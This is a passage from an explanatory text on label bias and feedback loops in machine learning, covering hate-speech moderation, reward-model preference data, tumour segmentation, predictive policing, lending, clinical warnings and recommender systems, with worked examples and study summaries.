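Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and affectionate within the community. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight systems' judgements with those of community members on 300 posts. The systems' agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The systems included older models such as GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

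Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt helped some systems and harmed others. When Chance and Chang's prompt stated that reclaimed language was allowed, ShieldGemma's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model thus flagged fewer harmless posts but was more likely to miss real abuse.

Automatic annotation is also unreliable in many other languages. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports widespread bias among 17 models labelling hate speech in Bangla, and says that small changes in the instructions changed the labels. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. They warn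 that an audit that reports only false positives can make a system seem fair in a language it handles badly, since a system that recognises no insults in a language won't flag harmless messages in it either.

### Preference labels for chatbots

To train a chatbot, developers also collect preference labels: an annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula connecting scores to choices is

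P(annotator prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. Suppose 70% of annotators belong to group A and 30% to group B, and that 80% of group A but only 20% of group B prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one. Overall, 62% of annotators prefer the blunt answer (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), so the reward model scores it 0.49 higher than the cautious one. If the model had been trained on group B's choices alone, it would have scored the blunt answer 1.39 lower than the cautious one. A chatbot trained on the pooled choices will lean towards blunt answers for both groups.

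Labels depend on who the annotators are, but *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders know little about the annotators behind most preference data. An exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. One model ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, another seven places lower in Asia and a third seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is chance, because rankings also varied considerably between random groups of 100 participants. All participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated, so it may understate the differences worldwide.

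Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for all Americans. If all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

Mire and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models inherit such biases, using questions and answers that a program had translated into African American English. On average, the models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often than with the originals, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores. But when people rather than a program had written both versions of a text, nine models significantly favoured African American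 English and six favoured mainstream English. Some of the bias in the first test may therefore be a reaction to unnatural translations.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) varied the dialect of the question while keeping the answer the same. Ten reward models gave higher average scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English. The effects were all small, and neither dialect was consistently penalized across problem types.

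The pattern is more stable for opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with survey answers from 60 American demographic groups. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, notably Southerners with less formal education, and prompting the models to take another group's perspective did not remove the bias. It is hard to say whether this bias comes from the annotators, because a reward model that barely distinguishes between the possible answers will match whichever group is most divided, whoever supplied its training data.

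### The biased ruler effect in breast-tumour outlines

Medical images allow a more direct test of label bias, because researchers can compare automatic labels with those of experts. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan had two outlines of the tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from a program trained on other scans. They measured how well two outlines agree with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

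Dice = 2 × size of the overlap / (size of outline 1 + size of outline 2)

The automatic outlines were less accurate for younger patients. An outline for a patient aged 40 or under was only about 70% as likely to score above 0.8 as one for a patient aged 55 or over. Parikh and colleagues then trained several models, using 349 patients from each of three age groups:

| Training labels | Test labels | Score, 40 or under | Score, 55 or over | Gap |
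|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, with some automatic labels for younger patients | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Expert, with some automatic labels for older patients | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, with equal numbers of easy and hard cases per age group | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

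The first two rows describe the same model and differ only in the test labels, yet the gap is 40% larger with the automatic labels. This is the biased ruler effect, in which biased test labels make an audit's estimate of the error gap between groups wrong. The same possibility made the chest X-ray study's results harder to interpret.

The last row shows a separate problem. Training on automatic labels increased the gap measured against expert labels by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066, so the new model was really worse for younger patients.

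Neither swapping labels nor balancing difficulty removed the original gap. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' tumours, which were 66% larger on average and more varied, are intrinsically harder to learn. This is plausible, but the swap was a weak test of whether label bias caused the gap, because it replaced expert outlines only where the automatic one was already close to them and two experts had rated it good. Although Parikh and colleagues call the gap stable, swapping older patients' labels raised it to 0.057, about as much as changing the evaluation labels did. Dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, also obscures tumour edges for radiologists, so even the 0.040 gap may partly reflect less accurate expert labels.

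### A measured gap that shrinks while the true gap grows

Biased labels can also hide a gap in performance between groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 photographs of faces with accurate outlines and shrank some of the women's outlines. They scored models by dividing the area shared by the predicted and labelled outlines by the total area the two covered. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points against the altered labels and 5.5 against the accurate ones. With three quarters shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the altered labels but rose to 17.0 against the accurate ones, so an auditor with only the altered labels would have reported an improvement.

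In a simplified example, a woman's face covers 100 pixels, and a shrunken outline covers 80 of them. The model outlines men perfectly and gives every woman whichever outline, full or shrunken, is more common in the training labels.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Pixels the model outlines | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 8 points | 0 points |
| 75% | 80 | 5 points | 20 points |
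| 100% | 80 | 0 points | 20 points |

At 40%, the model is right about every woman but is marked wrong whenever the test label is wrong. At 100%, the model and the test labels share an error, so the audit does not detect it. In general, errors in test labels tend to inflate a model's measured error rate if the model has not learned them, and to hide its mistakes if it has. A model is especially likely to have learned them when the same program labels both the training and the test data, or when one model's outputs become labels for the next.

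### Which corrections help

The easiest change is to keep every vote. In the example with five annotators, a model trained on the shares of votes (60%, 100% and 40%) can distinguish the greeting from the insult, which had the same majority label. Sap and colleagues recommend modelling this variation instead of averaging it away. But the shares still depend on who voted, and the greeting gets 60% only because four of the five annotators were outsiders.

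Weighting annotators addresses that. If the dialect speaker's vote counts four times, the greeting becomes inoffensive by 5 votes to 3 and the slight becomes offensive by 5 to 3. But one person then decides both cases. By the formula for effective sample size, the five weighted votes carry as much information as 3.2 equal ones, so recruiting more dialect speakers is better. The weights also need to be based on a characteristic that affects the labels. Weighting by race would have made little difference to the ratings of African American English in the 2021 study.

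An expert-labelled audit set shows whether other corrections worked, though it doesn't correct the training data itself. It can be fairly small. If a model wrongly flags about 20% of harmless messages, testing it on 200 expert-labelled harmless messages per group measures the difference between two groups' rates with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and using 1,000 per group reduces this to 1.8. The experts should label the messages without seeing the automatic labels, because someone who corrects an existing label may leave part of its error in place. For messages in a dialect, the experts should be people who speak it.

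Without such a set, developers can look for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions on data it was not trained on. When half the women's outlines in the face experiment were shrunken, Parikh and colleagues used this method to estimate label error rates of 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. It also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small. The signal was weaker when all the women's outlines were shrunken, because the model had learned the error.

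They also trained a model to draw everyone's outlines in the style of the group with better labels. When all the women's outlines had been shrunk, this cut the true gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. But the developer has to know which group has the better labels, and if both groups' labels are biased, the model will reproduce the bias.

### Tasks without a single true label

Label bias, as defined here, is a departure from a true answer Y, but some tasks arguably have no such answer. Whether a joke is offensive, or a blunt answer is better than a cautious one, may depend on who is asked, whereas a tumour has an edge even when radiologists disagree about where it is.

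A developer can define Y as the answer of a stated population, for example the share of a dialect's speakers who would find a message offensive. The annotators are then a sample of that population, and a badly chosen sample produces an error that others can measure. Chance and Chang's comparison with community members works this way.

The developer still has to choose the population. This is easy for the friendly greeting, because the outsiders misunderstood it. It is harder for the anti-Black posts, because annotators probably understood the words but disagreed about what counts as racist. Any rule for combining their votes, including a plain majority, favors one view of racism over another.

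Chatbot developers can avoid part of the problem by adapting answers to each user. But Kirk and colleagues caution that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or those of others. For instance, some users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

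## Feedback loops when decisions determine what is recorded

An annotator who misjudges one message does not change the next one. But when a police chief, a lender or a doctor acts on a prediction, the action affects what the records will contain, and a model retrained on those records learns partly from its own earlier output. The cycle has four steps:

1. Prediction: a model estimates the risk in each place or for each person.
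2. Decision: somebody uses the estimate to send a patrol, approve a loan or start a treatment.
3. Observation: the organisation records what happened, often only where it acted.
4. Retraining: a developer adds the new records to the data and fits the model again.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records contain 51 crimes from the first and 49 from the second. The police send their only patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime, and the patrol finds ten crimes a week. After ten weeks the records contain 151 crimes from the first district and 49 from the second, and after a year, 571 and 49. Every record is accurate, but the first district's share of recorded crime has grown from 51% to 92%.

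The share grows because the rule is all or nothing. If the police divided their patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first district would get 51% of the patrols and, on average, 51% of the new records. Its share would not tend to grow or to return to 50%.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the proportional rule using an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area where that crime was recorded. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

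Suppose an officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area. A's share of the balls, and so of the patrols, eventually settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 6,000 red and 4,000 black, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only half a point. A larger initial data set therefore makes A's final share more predictable without bringing its average any closer to the correct share of 50%.

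Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If x is B's current share of the balls, then

chance that the next new ball is B's = 0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is 52.4% when x is 50% and 72.0% when x is 70%. It always exceeds x, so B's share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although it should get only 52.4% of them.

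This shift can take a very long time. Starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance, B's share would take about 37 years to reach 60%. The loop runs faster when the areas differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimated drug-use rates for two areas of Oakland, California, in which each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the area with more drug use, although it should have received only 56.7% of them.

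### What residents' reports change

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w be the weight of these reports in the data and 1 − w the weight of crimes that officers discover. B's share stops changing when new records arrive in the same proportion as the existing ones:

x = b/(a + b), where b = 0.11 × [(1 − w)x + w] and a = 0.10 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]

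| Weight of residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (correct) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without eliminating it. But when crime rates are this similar, even a modest weight on reports removes most of the effect. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 30% and equal weights, B gets 82% of the patrols instead of 75%.

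These figures assume that residents of both areas report the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime actually occurred there. This is label bias, and it would occur even without a feedback loop. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This can show which records look unusual, but not how much crime is missing from them.

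### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

If officers spend 90% of their days in A, they will find about nine times as many crimes there even when the crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to the area's share of patrols. Let p be A's share, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. On any day,

chance of a new record from A = p × λ_A × (1 − p)

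chance of a new record from B = (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B no matter how the police divide their time. For example, with a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area, 900 visits to A produce about 90 records and 100 visits to B produce about 10. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves about nine from each area.

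This method throws away 82 of 100 records. Importance weighting corrects the same imbalance and keeps every record. It divides each area's count by that area's share of patrols (90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100). Neither method works for an area that officers never visit.

Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime from the place and time of past incidents. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the program each day on the previous 180 days of data. The shares of patrols varied widely between runs without the correction, but with it they fluctuated around the correct value, though still with a lot of noise. The correction only filters the program's inputs, so a police department could use it without access to the code.

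But the correction assumes that a visit reveals crime equally well everywhere. If officers search more people per visit in A, they will find more crime there for the same amount of offending, and it will preserve that difference.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) contains the best-known evidence of bias in predictive policing. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug users were spread much more evenly across the city. The places the algorithm selected for extra patrols on each day of 2011 would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was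 about the same.

That result shows bias in the existing records, but not a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not add crimes to the data. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which extra patrols increased the number of crimes observed in targeted places by 20%. The algorithm's predictions for those places then rose further and further above its predictions for the rest of the city. This shows that the algorithm would respond to such an increase, but Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure. Lum acknowledges in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) that the comparison with drug use also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live.

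The main contrary evidence comes from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. At random, the map came either from an algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.)

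| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black people's share of these | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Arrests inside the mapped areas | 169 | 326 |
| Black people's share of these | 49% | 56% |

These totals combine the three divisions and cover Black, Latino and white people. Neither difference in ethnic shares was statistically significant. Arrests inside the mapped areas roughly doubled, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it.

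For the divisions as a whole, this is good evidence that switching to the algorithm did not change who was arrested. The evidence is much weaker for the mapped areas, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the seven-point rise in the Black share runs from −2 to +17 points. The experiment could easily have missed a substantial increase there. Arrests also made up only 1.6% of the police's contacts with the public, and the study had no data on stops or searches. It also could not show whether arrests were fair to begin with, since it compared the algorithm only with analysts in the same police force.

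The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so patrols influenced its data less than they would have influenced data on drug crime. And because the two kinds of day alternated in the same places, any crimes found on one kind of day would presumably have entered the records behind both maps. A bias that built up over months would have affected both maps, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

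The Oakland and Los Angeles results are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

The direction of the bias can also vary between cities. When Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, the predictive systems were fairer and more accurate than traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers to places where crime has been high. But the predictive systems' bias grew faster, and they sometimes sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

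### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

A prediction can create a loop only if somebody acts on it. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 US police agencies and found that the predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used the program to direct patrols.

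PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. SoundThinking took over parts of the business but says it did not buy the prediction technology. It sells its own patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter, and claims that the number of customers more than doubled in 2024 (SoundThinking, 2025).

In Britain, Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 police forces that had used predictive systems, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025) announced a crime map for England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The map is to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. Criminal records and data on known offenders depend on whom police have investigated before, so they carry more risk of a feedback loop than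 victims' reports do.

Crime forecasting is not among the first-year priorities of Britain's new national centre for AI in policing, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The centre plans a public register of the AI tools that police forces use and their risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Union's AI Act bans predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits, but does not ban predictions about places.

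### Loans the bank never made

Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring and lending have a similar structure. Repayment is a selective label, known only for approved applicants, so the feedback loop in lending usually leaves a group with too little data rather than too much.

Suppose 90% of applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the bank needs a repayment rate of 85% to break even. It has records of 1,000 loans to group A but only 20 to group B. There is a 13% chance that 16 or fewer of those 20 borrowers repaid, in which case the bank would estimate group B's repayment rate at 80% or less and stop lending to it. The bank would then get no new repayment data on group B, so retraining would produce the same estimate every year. Such a mistake is practically impossible for group A because the bank has 1,000 records. The bank would therefore refuse every creditworthy applicant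 in group B and none in group A.

The bank would eventually correct an error in the other direction. If only 80% of group B would repay but the first 20 borrowers did unusually well, the bank would keep lending, see more defaults and lower its estimate. So the bank will tend to correct estimates that are too high and keep those that are too low. This harms the smaller group more because chance has a larger effect on its early results.

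The refusals may also affect applicants' later records. Someone who can't get a first loan can't build a repayment history, so the next lender has less evidence in their favour.

### A warning that prevents the outcome it predicts

In medicine, acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients whose predicted risk of sudden deterioration is at least 20%. Among patients with a certain pattern of pulse and blood results, 40% would deteriorate without extra care. The model learned this from old records, so it flags these patients. Staff give them extra care, and only 10% deteriorate.

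Of every 100 flagged patients, 10 deteriorate, 30 would have deteriorated without the extra care, and 60 would have been fine anyway. An auditor who compares the warnings with the outcomes will count 90 false positives, including the 30 patients whom the extra care kept from deteriorating. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records alone, it will estimate a 10% risk for the pattern and stop flagging these patients, and 40% of them will deteriorate the next year.

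The loop can also create or reverse a gap between groups. Suppose staff respond quickly to warnings about group 1, of whom 10% deteriorate, but slowly to warnings about group 2, of whom 30% deteriorate. A retrained model that can distinguish the groups will stop flagging group 1, because the warnings kept its recorded rate of deterioration low, and will continue flagging group 2. The following year, 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 will deteriorate.

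Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording each warning and how staff responded, so that developers can estimate how high a patient's risk would have been without extra care. Developers can only do this if some comparable patients did not receive that care. If staff treated everyone the model flagged, they have to rely on records from before the hospital used the model, which become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

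### Stable points and their limits

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that affect the outcomes they predict. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. A model θ_S is stable if it has the lowest possible average loss on the data that its own use produces:

θ_S = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ_S)

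Retraining a stable model on its new data therefore gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when θ changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or θ changes. The condition means that people must not react too strongly to the model. When it fails, retraining may never converge. The proof also requires a smooth loss with a single minimum, which rules out most neural networks.

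To see how this works, suppose hospital staff respond gradually instead of at a threshold. For a group of similar patients, the model gives a single predicted risk θ, and staff prevent a share s × θ of the cases that would otherwise occur. The observed risk is then

0.4 × (1 − sθ)

With squared loss, the condition becomes 0.4s < 1, so s must be below 2.5. If s is 2, successive models predict risks of 40%, 8%, 34% and 13%, and eventually settle near 22%. If s is 2.5, they alternate between 40% and 0% forever. The condition also fails with a fixed threshold for action, as in the earlier example, because the response jumps at the threshold.

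At the stable point in this example, the model predicts a 22% risk and 22% of patients deteriorate. It is perfectly calibrated, yet patients are worse off than under the original model, whose prediction of 40% led staff to intervene so that only 8% deteriorated. A fixed prediction of 31% would also have a lower average squared error, 0.154 compared with 0.173 at the stable point. But only 15% of patients would then deteriorate, so retraining would move the model away from 31%.

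A stable model can also have unequal error rates between groups, since stability is defined only by average loss on the data that the model produces. The bank that stopped lending to group B has a stable model because its new data come entirely from group A, and refitting on them gives no reason to change the estimate for group B. Yet the model wrongly refuses 100% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 0% in group A.

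### Random exploration and who pays for it

Making some decisions at random, known as exploration, can break a feedback loop. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a year from group B and approves 50 of them at random. If 90% of these borrowers repay, the bank can estimate the group's repayment rate from one year's loans with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which may be precise enough to start lending to the group again.

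Suppose each repaid loan earns the bank $300 and each default costs it $1,700, so it breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay. If only 70% of group B would repay, the 50 loans lose the bank about $15,000. If 90% would repay, refusing the whole group costs the bank about $100,000 in lost profit every year. The experiment therefore costs the bank much less than a lasting mistake would. But if the true rate is 70%, 15 people are left with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record. The bank can limit this harm by offering smaller loans or forgiving some of the debts.

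In a hospital, exploration can do much more harm. If 1,000 patients a year have the 40% risk described above and the hospital withholds warnings from a random 50, about 20 of them will deteriorate instead of 5. No improvement in the records could justify this when doctors already know that the extra care works. Random withholding is easier to defend for patients close to the threshold, where doctors don't know whether the care does more good than harm, and when it is done with the safeguards of a clinical trial.

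Exploration is generally easier to justify when it gives people something they would otherwise have been refused, such as a loan or a diagnostic test. Withholding a warning or searching someone without suspicion puts the burden on a person who may gain nothing. Police can randomise which streets they patrol without randomising whom they stop, though residents of heavily policed areas may still find extra patrols a burden.

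Developers also need to use the data from random decisions correctly. In the urn with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose the officer chooses an area by coin toss on a tenth of days, but every discovered crime still enters the records. B's long-run share of the records falls from 100% to 70%, still well above the correct 52%. Using only the crimes found on the random days, or weighting each crime by the inverse of the chance that its area was patrolled that day, would remove the error.

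Sometimes an organisation's decisions already vary in a useful way. If applicants reach strict and lenient loan officers more or less at random, the lenient officers will approve some people whom the strict officers would have refused, and the lender can see how those people repay. This avoids new experiments, but it provides no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

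## Feedback loops in recommender systems and in training on model output

A recommender system chooses the songs, films, products or posts that each person sees. It lists the items with the highest scores for each user first, the platform logs the user's clicks, and the developer retrains the system on them. The log has no clicks on items the system never showed, just as a bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused.

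Users can click only on items they see. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never noticed it, and a system that doesn't distinguish the two has exposure bias. One common result is popularity bias, in which the system recommends popular items more than their appeal justifies.

### How an early lead grows

Suppose an app lists two songs on every page and puts the one with more recorded clicks on top. Every visitor looks at the top song, but only half look at the one below it. A visitor who looks at a song has a 20% chance of clicking on it. Song A starts with 510 clicks and song B with 490, and 1,000 people visit in each round. On average, A gets 200 new clicks per round and B gets 100.

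| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 510 | 490 | 51% |
| After 1 round | 710 | 590 | 55% |
| After 5 rounds | 1,510 | 990 | 60% |
| After 20 rounds | 4,510 | 2,490 | 64% |

A's share approaches 67%, although users like both songs equally. If the page had room for only one song, B would get no further clicks, like the district that lost its only patrol. Counting how often the app displayed each song doesn't help, because it displayed both on every page and has no record of who looked at the lower one.

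### Simulated users with minority tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and every user chose one item according to how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. An item in second place counted 57% as much as the same item in first place. The simulation compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one based on the users' true tastes.

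The similarity between two users was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. When a recommender was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect then faded. When it was retrained in each of 90 rounds, they grew more and more alike without getting items they liked better. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become most like their nearest neighbour. This is only a correlation, though, and a recommender that represents unusual tastes badly could cause both the lower benefit and the greater similarity.

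*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) tested three recommenders in a 20-round simulation, starting from about a million film ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women on the website MovieLens. In each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendation lists, with a higher chance for films nearer the top, and the program added these films to their profiles. Over time, all three recommenders suggested more popular films and a smaller part of the catalogue. The mix of genres also changed more in women's profiles than in men's, and women's profiles moved towards the average of all users, which men's ratings dominated.

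Some of this follows from the simulation's set-up. The simulated users chose by rank alone, so a woman could not skip a highly ranked film she would have disliked. Women also started with fewer ratings (an average of 144 each, against 174 for men), so the same number of new films changed their profiles more. The profiles are the system's record of people's tastes, and that record can drift while the tastes stay the same.

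The simulations show that retraining can produce these effects, but not how large they are on a real platform. Mansoury and colleagues write that a live test would have been ideal but they had no access to a platform. Public data sets are a poor substitute for a live test. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens itself recommends films, so its ratings already reflect an earlier recommender, and testing on them favours new systems that resemble the old one. The effect of list position on clicks is well documented on real websites, but the claim that the feedback loop harms minority users more than others rests mainly on simulation.

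### Correcting for what users saw

The usual correction is a form of importance weighting. If p is the chance that a user saw an item, the developer counts each click on it as 1/p clicks:

estimated appeal = (1/n) × sum over n users of (click / p)

Here a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. If someone has a probability p of seeing a song and would click on it 20% of the time after seeing it, their overall chance of clicking is p × 20%. Dividing by p recovers the 20%. In each round of the example, A's corrected count is 200/1 = 200 and B's is 100/0.5 = 200, so the songs tie. Dividing by p is called the inverse-propensity correction because p is also called the propensity.

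It becomes unreliable when p is small. If r is the true appeal, then

standard error = √((r/p − r²)/n)

For r = 20% and 1,000 users, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points if everyone sees the song, 1.9 if half do and 14 if only 1% do. At 1%, the app gets an average of two clicks, each counting 100 times, and about one time in seven it gets none and estimates the song's appeal at zero. Developers can cap the weights to limit this variation. In that case, a cap of 10 reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, but it also lowers the average estimate to 2%, which brings back most of the bias against rarely seen songs.

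Showing some items at random guarantees every item some chance of exposure and lets the developer measure p. If the app orders the two songs at random on 10% of its pages, after 20 rounds each song will have appeared about 1,000 times in each position. If a song gets 200 clicks on top and 100 below, p is 0.5 for the lower position. Users lose little from this. But if 100,000 random showings were spread over a million songs, most songs would never be shown, so a large platform would have to randomise among a shorter list of candidates and would learn nothing about the rest.

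Chaney and colleagues report that in a preliminary test, weighting made their simulated users less alike and gave them items they liked better. But weighting can't correct every bias in clicks. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes conformity bias, the tendency of users to behave like the majority. If people click on a song because its play count is high, we can't tell whether they like it from knowing that they saw it.

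### When badly served users leave

People can also disappear from the data because the system works badly for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in each group as follows:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

Suppose that every month 1,000 new people from each of two groups join a service, and the share of each group that leaves equals its error rate. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 1,000/0.10 = 10,000 users, and a group with a 20% error rate levels off at 5,000. A developer who retrains on current users then has half as many examples from the group that already had more errors.

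The gap can widen even if it begins as a small difference in group size. Suppose an app reads text aloud at a single speed, which it resets every month to the average of its users' preferences. Group 1 prefers 140 words a minute and group 2 prefers 180. Each group's loss is the squared difference between the app's speed and the group's preferred speed, with the difference measured in units of 20 words a minute. A fraction exp(−loss) of each group's users stays each month, and each group gains 1,000 new users a month.

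| Month | Group 1 users | Group 2 users | Speed | Group 1 staying | Group 2 staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 158.8 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,911 | 1,368 | 156.7 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 2,732 | 1,187 | 152.1 | 69% | 14% |

If both groups had exactly 1,582 users, the speed would stay at 160. But any difference in size grows by about 10% a month at first, because the larger group pulls the speed towards its own preference and then loses fewer users.

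GDRO, which minimises the worst-off group's loss, would fix the speed at 160, whatever the groups' sizes. The same share of each group would then stay, and both would return to about 1,582 users. But GDRO requires knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this by minimising

average of (max(0, loss − η))²

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. Cases with a loss below η count for nothing, and the squaring gives the largest losses the most weight. In month 20 of the example, the losses are 0.37 for group 1 and 1.94 for group 2. With η = 0.5, only group 2's losses count, so the speed moves back towards its preference.

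In their simulation, two equally large groups began with similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, chance differences grew until almost nobody from one group remained after 500 rounds. The robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. They also tested text autocompletion by asking online workers to retype tweets, then rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the program. For tweets in African American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue from 70% to 85%. They projected the loss of users over time from these answers, because nobody had the chance to leave a service.

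The method may concentrate training on label errors instead of on a neglected group, because wrongly labelled cases also have a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions such as loans or university admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### When a model's labels become training data

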